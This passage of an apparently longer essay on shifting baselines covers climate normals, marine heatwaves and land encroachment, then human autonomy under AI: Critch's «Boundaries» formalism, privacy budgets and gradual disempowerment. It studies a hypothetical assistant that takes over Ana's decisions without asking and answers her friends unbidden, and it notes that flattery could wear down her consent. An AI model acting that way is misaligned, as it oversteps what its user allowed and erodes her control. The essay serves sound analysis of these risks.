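No one has a claim against the weather, so people can choose a climate baseline according to what they want to know. The WMO's moving thirty-year normals help people make decisions about the near future. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* gives examples such as forecasting peak energy demand and recommending crops and planting times. A farmer who chose a planting date from the average frost dates of 1961–1990 might wait longer than necessary every spring.

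Updating the baseline can make a warming place appear to have cooled. Suppose a place warms by exactly 0.02 °C every year. In 2020, forecasters compare the temperature with the average for 1981–2010 and report that the year was 0.49 °C above normal. In 2021, they switch to the average for 1991–2020 and report 0.31 °C above normal, although 2021 was warmer. If they had used the 1961–1990 average in both years, they would have reported 0.89 °C and then 0.91 °C.

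This is why WMO keeps 1961–1990 for judging long-term change, though that period can change too. PreventionWeb's *Scientists urge more frequent updates of 30-year climate baselines* says that, under the proposal for two periods, scientists would keep the older one until there is "a compelling scientific case for changing it". The recent baseline moves every ten years by default, while anyone who wants to move the older one has to justify it.

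WMO uses a still older period, 1850–1900, to track warming against the temperature targets of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. By that measure, 2020 was about 1.2 °C above the pre-industrial level. A 1961–1990 baseline would leave out earlier warming, giving governments too low a figure for a target measured from the nineteenth century.

### Marine heatwaves

*Fixed or shifting baselines* describes a dispute among ocean scientists over whether to define marine heatwaves relative to a set period in the past or a baseline that follows long-term warming.

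Amaya (2023), a comment in *Nature*, compares predictions made with fixed and shifting baselines. A prominent 2019 study with a fixed baseline predicted that large areas of the world's oceans would be warmer than the old heatwave threshold by 2100. With a shifting baseline, the predicted changes are more subtle and affect only certain regions, such as the north-east Pacific. *Marine heatwave*, an encyclopedia article, reports a projection that heatwaves in the tropical Indian Ocean would increase from 20 days a year in 1970–2000 to between 220 and 250 by the end of this century, which it describes as a near-permanent heatwave.

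A simple calculation shows how far the methods can diverge on the same water. Suppose daily temperatures are normally distributed around the seasonal average, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the sea warms by 0.03 °C a year. A heatwave day is one that is hotter than 90% of the days at that time of year in the baseline period. (Real definitions also require the heat to last for several days.)

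| Warming so far | Heatwave days a year, fixed baseline | Baseline of the preceding thirty years | Trend subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 °C | 142 | about 71 | 37 |
| 2 °C | 279 | about 71 | 37 |
| 3 °C | 349 | about 71 | 37 |

The thirty-year baseline gives about 71 days because its midpoint is always about fifteen years in the past, when the sea was almost half a degree cooler. After the first increase, the count stays at that level, so a port official couldn't use it to tell whether the sea had warmed by 1 °C or 3 °C. With the fixed baseline, the official would know that the sea was much warmer, but the count is close to its maximum after 3 °C of warming.

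Part of this problem comes from counting days. If the official instead recorded how many degrees the water was above the old average, the figure could keep rising, and an unusually hot week would still stand out from the weeks around it. A fixed baseline is more useful with a measure that has no upper limit.

Amaya wants a clear distinction because fishing businesses and coastal communities have different options for slow warming and for a short burst of heat. They might close a fishery for a month during a burst, but if the warmth were permanent, they would have to catch different species or move. Calling both of them heatwaves could lead people to spend money on the wrong response.

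A marine species that has adapted to warmer water may suffer only when the temperature rises above the recent average, but one that hasn't will suffer from the full rise from past temperatures. Smith and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state which baseline they use and to consider what it implies about the ability of organisms, ecosystems and people to adapt. Choosing a baseline that assumes a coral has adapted doesn't establish that it has. The people in the Twitter study stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, apparently without adapting to them.

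### When is updating defensible?

The case for updating the baseline is strongest when someone has to act on present conditions. A farmer choosing a planting date needs to know the recent climate, and a village sharing out water needs to know who is short of it now. Neither is trying to measure a loss. If the farmer later sues a company for altering the local climate, the recent average is the wrong baseline.

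Updating the baseline is also easier to defend when the party that gains from it didn't cause the change. This is true of a river that drifts and of group F's children, but not of the neighbour, or of a country that emitted heavily and then wants to fish in waters that a drowned island used to control. If the party did cause the change, payment for the earlier loss can make a new baseline acceptable, as with the six houses.

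Reliance on the new state is another good reason to move the baseline, but only if the reliance is real. For example, families have made their homes in the houses, and a species may have adapted to warmer water. A lack of complaints is poor evidence of such reliance, because the victims may have given up or may never have known what they lost.

Whether to set the timetable in advance should depend on whether anyone can exploit it. WMO can announce its updates decades ahead because the schedule doesn't affect how fast the atmosphere warms. If the village did the same, people would rush to encroach before every update. The village would do better to require a separate decision for each move, made by people who don't stand to gain from it.

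These conditions can conflict. The reliance of F's children on the water supports moving the baseline, but it results from a wrong their parents committed, which counts against moving it. Waldron gives priority to urgent need. That is reasonable for water in a drought, but a family's wish to keep a slightly larger garden wouldn't outweigh the owner's claim.

### Using two baselines together

Much of the dispute goes away if people keep the old baseline when they adopt a new one. The total loss then divides into two parts:

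old baseline − present state = (old baseline − new baseline) + (new baseline − present state)

Suppose the village accepts 16 m as the new baseline in year thirty, and the neighbour keeps encroaching for another ten years, until the plot is 15 m wide. The plot has then lost 5 m in total, 4 m before the update and 1 m since. An owner who has only the new baseline sees a loss of 1 m, while one who has only the old baseline sees all 5 m but can't tell whether the neighbour has stopped. Of the 5 m, the neighbour took 4 m and the stream took 1 m.

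Marine scientists can divide up the excess warmth of a hot week in the same way. If the water is 3 °C above its 1982–2011 average, and the long-term trend accounts for 2 °C, the remaining 1 °C is the short-term departure. A coral that hasn't adapted has to survive all 3 °C, while a fishery manager who has already planned for the trend can concentrate on the short-term departure.

The village can also attach a limit to each baseline. Suppose it updates the recent baseline every three years and allows a loss of at most 0.5 m from that baseline and at most 5 m from the original plot. If the neighbour takes 10 cm a year, he never exceeds the first limit, but he reaches the second in year forty and exceeds it in year forty-one. If he instead takes 0.6 m in year thirty-one, he exceeds the first limit at once, although the total loss is only 4.6 m.

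Without a limit on the total, keeping the old baseline may have little effect. Officials could publish the 5 m figure every year and still approve each new 10 cm because it is small. Anthropic's current policy on absolute risk has a similar gap.

Keeping two baselines also takes extra work, because someone has to preserve the old records and keep new measurements comparable with them. If surveyors measured the original plot from the middle of a hedge 1 m thick and now measure from its edge, the recorded width changes by half a metre even if the hedge hasn't moved. They can account for this by measuring both ways in the same year and recording the difference.

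## Where should the baseline lie when the protected thing is an agent?

People are harder to measure against a past state than a plot of land is, because they learn, change their minds and hand some of their decisions to others, often by choice. A limit on encroachment against a person therefore needs a baseline from which intrusions count as losses but changes the person chose do not.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define such an intrusion. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he uses "boundary" for whatever physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence round a family's yard, a firewall or a national border. He thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

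### Measuring a crossing

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, also from 2022, Critch divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

- V_t is the inside of the living system, such as a person's thoughts and organs
- A_t is the active boundary, through which the inside affects the outside, such as hands and speech
- P_t is the passive boundary, through which the outside affects the inside, such as eyes and ears
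- E_t is the environment, meaning everything else

He models the boundary as an approximate Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration, as a flow of information:

Infil = Agg_t Mut((V_(t+1), A_(t+1)); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

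Mut is mutual information, the number of bits one thing reveals about another. The formula measures how much the environment reveals about a person's next thoughts and actions, beyond what the person's present state and senses already reveal. Agg combines the results for all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. A mirror-image formula measures the outward leak.

Suppose a stranger has wired a motor to Ana's arm and tosses a coin to decide whether to move it left or right. Nothing about Ana predicts the movement, but the stranger's remote control predicts it perfectly, so the infiltration in that step is 1 bit. If the stranger instead asks her to move her arm left and she does, the request reaches her through her ears. Once we know what she heard, knowing what the stranger did doesn't help us predict her movement, so the infiltration is zero.

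This is sensible for polite requests, but it also means lies and flattery count as zero if they arrive through the senses in the ordinary way. An assistant could score zero even if it talked Ana into giving up all her decisions.

### Do the posts name a reference time?

Neither post chooses a date and uses the boundary at that time as the standard later boundaries should match. *Part 3a* mentions an "earliest time of interest", but this is only the start of the model's history. It also mentions an interval over which a single decision rule describes the system well, but doesn't specify which interval to choose.

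The formula works like a moving baseline because at each step it takes V_t, the person's present inner state, as given. If an earlier intrusion changed Ana's thoughts, the changed thoughts are part of Ana at the next step. The choice of Agg also matters. If fifty steps each leak 0.02 bits, the average and the maximum are both 0.02 bits, the same as for one step, while the sum is 1 bit. Critch suggests averages and maximums as examples, but a designer worried about gradual encroachment would need the sum.

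*Part 1* comes closest to specifying a reference time when it discusses bargaining. Standard theories of bargaining need a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Critch suggests that boundaries can help define it, because people who fail to agree can go home and mind their own business. To find the disagreement point, he asks what protections already exist "going into the negotiation".

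Setting the baseline at what an agent would now get without a deal rewards earlier encroachment. Suppose Ana and a company are dividing $100, and without a deal Ana would get $40 and the company nothing. If both value money in proportion to the amount, the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, gives each side what it would get without a deal plus half of what remains. Ana gets $70. If the company has already made her so dependent on its product that she would get only $20 without a deal, she gets $60, and the company gains $10 from having weakened her.

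Critch also asks whether the two sides would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on. What the company did might fail that test, but the test doesn't give a date for the baseline either.

### Boundaries that ought to change

A fixed date is hard to choose for a living thing. One reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked when a baby gets its full boundaries, since it has none before conception and might have them at 10, 15 or 20. The same reader asked about a dying person who loses agency over years. If we fixed Ana's boundary at the age of five, her parents would still choose her bedtime when she was an adult.

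The boundary also has to move physically. A person may walk left or right when the phone rings, so no set of places chosen in advance will enclose her. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the mathematics doesn't pick out a unique or stationary boundary. But a boundary can follow Ana's skin across a room while the standard for when it may be cut stays fixed, so a moving boundary doesn't require a baseline that accepts every past intrusion.

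Setting the boundary from the present situation has the opposite fault. Suppose an action counts as an intrusion if it makes a model of ordinary human behaviour less accurate, for example a model in which people can walk to the next street. Walling Ana into her house is then an intrusion. But if someone has already locked her in, walling her in doesn't make the model any less accurate, so it doesn't count as an intrusion.

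Critch uses a form of consent to account for changes that an agent wants. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Bailey's boundary is crossed but not violated, because Bailey opened it by following its own decision rule. This rule is a function that predicts the organism's next inner state and action from its present inner state, actions and senses. It can include how a person learns, so it can allow for growth.

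In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI safety researcher known as davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. He says that avoiding such interference requires "boundary protocols", rules for crossings that people permit, and that he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. He also calls the model's single clock for the whole world inadequate and would prefer to record only which events can influence which others. A baseline could still work without a shared clock if it referred to an event, such as Ana's first contact with an assistant.

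### An assistant that takes over decisions

Suppose Ana makes 40 kinds of decision for herself when she starts using an AI assistant. For ten months, she agrees to hand over one kind a month, each time after the assistant explains what it will do, what she might lose and how she can take the decision back. For the next twenty months, it takes over another each month without asking, and she doesn't object. She still makes 10 kinds herself.

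She has lost control of one decision compared with the previous month, 30 compared with first contact, and 20 compared with the state she last agreed to with full information. A floor of retained abilities might instead require that she can still read a bank statement, get medical help, reach her friends and switch off the assistant, however many decisions she has handed over.

| What happens | First contact | Last informed agreement | Floor of abilities |
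| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana agrees to let the assistant order her groceries | loss | no loss | no breach |
| It starts answering her friends without asking, though she still could | loss | loss | no breach |
| She hands over her money, accepting that she may get out of practice, and later can't read a bank statement | loss | no loss | breach |
| She learns Spanish and agrees with the assistant that she will write her own Spanish letters, but it takes them over | no loss | loss | no breach |

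First contact is a good baseline for keeping a record, but using it as a limit would make the assistant refuse to order groceries for someone who had asked it to, which is the kind of interference the Sushi agent showed. It also wouldn't protect anything Ana learned later. If she developed dementia, the measured loss would include abilities she would have lost without any assistant. Researchers could compare many users with similar people who don't have an assistant, but that would measure the average effect, not the effect on Ana.

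The floor has the same weakness as the village's minimum width, because the assistant may take everything above it, including her letters to friends.

Setting the baseline at Ana's last informed agreement fits the table best, because it counts the groceries as harmless and the letters as a loss. The baseline can move because the person who bears the loss agreed to it, a reason the neighbour with the hedge never had. But this works only as long as Ana's agreement is meaningful.

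### When the steps change the judgement that consents

At first contact, suppose Ana wouldn't accept making fewer than 30 kinds of decision herself. If that minimum never changes, she stops after ten handovers. Now suppose she gets used to each handover, and her minimum drops by q every time. After n handovers she makes 40 − n kinds of decision and her minimum is 30 − qn. The two meet when:

n = 10 / (1 − q)

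Ana stops after twenty handovers if q is 0.5, but hands over all forty if q is 0.75. Even if she has full information and agrees sincerely every time, the baseline still moves to a state she would have refused at the start. The self-torturer could at least try out setting 0 every week, but Ana can't try out her old judgement.

A falling minimum isn't always a bad sign. She may have learned that the assistant books trains better than she does and that she doesn't miss doing it. The same q could also come from flattery, or from her losing the habit of deciding. The infiltration formula can't separate these causes, because all of them can reach her through her senses.

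One response is to look for a judgement that the assistant hasn't influenced. That looks difficult if, as Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment*, people's preferences are layered and changing, and people form them partly through interaction with adaptive technology. They conclude that designers shouldn't treat preferences as fixed targets, and propose governing how preferences change over time. On that view, technology had already shaped Ana's judgement when she first used the assistant, since she had a phone and a search engine.

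Ana could write down her minimum when she first uses the assistant and allow herself to lower it only after a month without it. This would slow the decline without binding her forever, though a month may be too short to recover a skill she hasn't used for years. She could also ask a friend who doesn't use the assistant, if she still has one.

A more promising approach is to include in the floor the abilities that consent depends on. Ana could then hand over her groceries or her letters by agreement, but her agreement wouldn't permit anyone to take away her ability to understand an offer, compare it with alternatives and refuse it. This still wouldn't hold q at zero, because someone can fully understand an offer and want things that she would once have found appalling.

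### Privacy budgets as a running total

A running total doesn't depend on Ana's later judgement. Privacy researchers have a precise version of one, called differential privacy, for organisations that publish statistics from personal data. A randomised procedure M has differential privacy at level ε if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are any two databases that differ only in one person's record, S is any set of possible results, and e is the constant 2.718…. The privacy parameter ε limits how much a release can reveal about anyone. If ε is zero, a person's record has no effect on the probability of any result.

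Suppose a survey asks whether Ana has a certain illness, and she protects herself by answering truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely if she has the illness, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. Someone who thought she had a 1% chance of being ill should raise that estimate to about 3% after a "yes". If the survey asks five times, and she randomizes each answer independently and says "yes" every time, those answers are 3⁵ = 243 times as likely if she is ill, which raises the estimate from 1% to 71%.

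In general, the probabilities of independent releases multiply. Over k releases, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), so the total privacy loss can be as high as kε. It may be smaller because answers can cancel out. For example, three "yes" answers and two "no" answers reveal no more than a single "yes". Researchers can calculate a tighter limit for many releases if they accept a tiny probability of a larger leak, but the guarantee still weakens with every release.

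A privacy budget caps this total. With a budget of 5.5, the organisation can ask Ana five times and must then stop, even though the sixth question would be no more revealing than the first. If the organisation renews the budget every January, the budget becomes a step limit with year-long steps. After ten years, it has asked 50 times and the total is about 55. The old answers still count because Ana has had the same illness throughout and nobody can unpublish them.

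Renewal is easier to defend when each year's data concern something new, such as which films Ana watched that year. Even then, new data can expose lasting facts. If an organisation publishes data on her journeys every month, repeated trips to the same clinic may reveal her illness.

Ana could have a similar budget for handovers, counted from first contact and never renewed. Unlike published data, decisions can be taken back, so the budget should give her credit when she does this. Choosing the unit is harder, because choosing a brand of soap and choosing a cancer treatment each count as one decision, and no equivalent of ε measures how much more the second one matters. Bits of infiltration wouldn't work as the unit, since persuasion can count as zero. Someone has to choose the weights, preferably before the assistant has had years to influence the choice.

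### Gradual disempowerment

Whole societies might lose control in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through many small shifts, without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
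2. If AI does the work instead, that need disappears, and people also have less money and leverage with which to steer.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to make the switch, and those that refuse lose ground.
4. Losses spread, because companies can use economic power to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People could therefore end up permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which could even lead to extinction.

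Their evidence for the second step includes rentier states, which are funded by sources such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

Consent gives little protection here, because every manager can agree to a step without anyone agreeing to the combined effect. A manager who lets AI approve loans may have an excellent reason, such as a competitor that already approves them faster. The fishers on Sainte-Marie faced much the same problem.

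Kulveit and colleagues don't name a reference year, and they say that for many of these systems we lack "external reference points" for measuring how well they serve people. Their argument implies several baselines. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but their share of influence falls, so the baseline is the share they used to have. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, so the baseline is the level at which those needs are met. They also count it as an enormous loss if humanity can no longer direct resources to its own ends, even if living standards never fall. Here the baseline is a future in which people had kept control.

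These baselines can give different results. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share going to people falls from 60% to 12%. People's income doubles from 60 units to 120, which puts them further above the floor, but their share has fallen by four-fifths.

To track such changes, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that humans create. If statisticians start collecting these figures now, they can serve as a fixed baseline later. One existing measure, labour's share of US GDP, had stayed at around 60% for over a century when they wrote, according to their paper. The case for gradual disempowerment rests more on mechanisms and historical comparisons than on a measured loss.

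### Objections to the argument

People can lose work without losing control. A shop owner who hires a manager makes fewer decisions but can still fire the manager. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI can add to people's abilities, and they list distinguishing this from a harmful loss of influence as an open question. Until someone answers it, a falling labour share could reflect either added ability or lost influence.

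*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for much of their work, the second step would fail for that work. This is a good reason to doubt that the process will finish, but a weaker reason to dismiss the earlier losses, because people who had already lost skills and bargaining power wouldn't automatically get them back.

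Another objection is that people would notice and stop it. Research on shifting baselines gives some reason to doubt that they would notice, but Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that people may see exactly what is happening and still lack the power to change it. The companies that gain from it have more money to spend on politics. If the state taxes AI and uses the revenue to pay everyone, people will rely for income on a state that no longer needs them.

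That last step is plausible but not certain. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians still compete for their votes. But those states still need workers' taxes, so the pensioners' position may not show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

The choice of baseline also determines whose influence is protected. Kulveit and colleagues say they aren't claiming that present systems are just, and restoring everyone's share of influence as of 2025 would give most of it back to people who already had far more than others. A floor for each person avoids this, but one set at basic needs would prompt action too late, because people who can't afford food are in a poor position to enforce anything. The floor would have to be high enough that people who fell to it could still vote out a government or shut down an AI system. Similarly, the neighbour's trees made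 the plot more expensive for its owner to recover with every year of delay.
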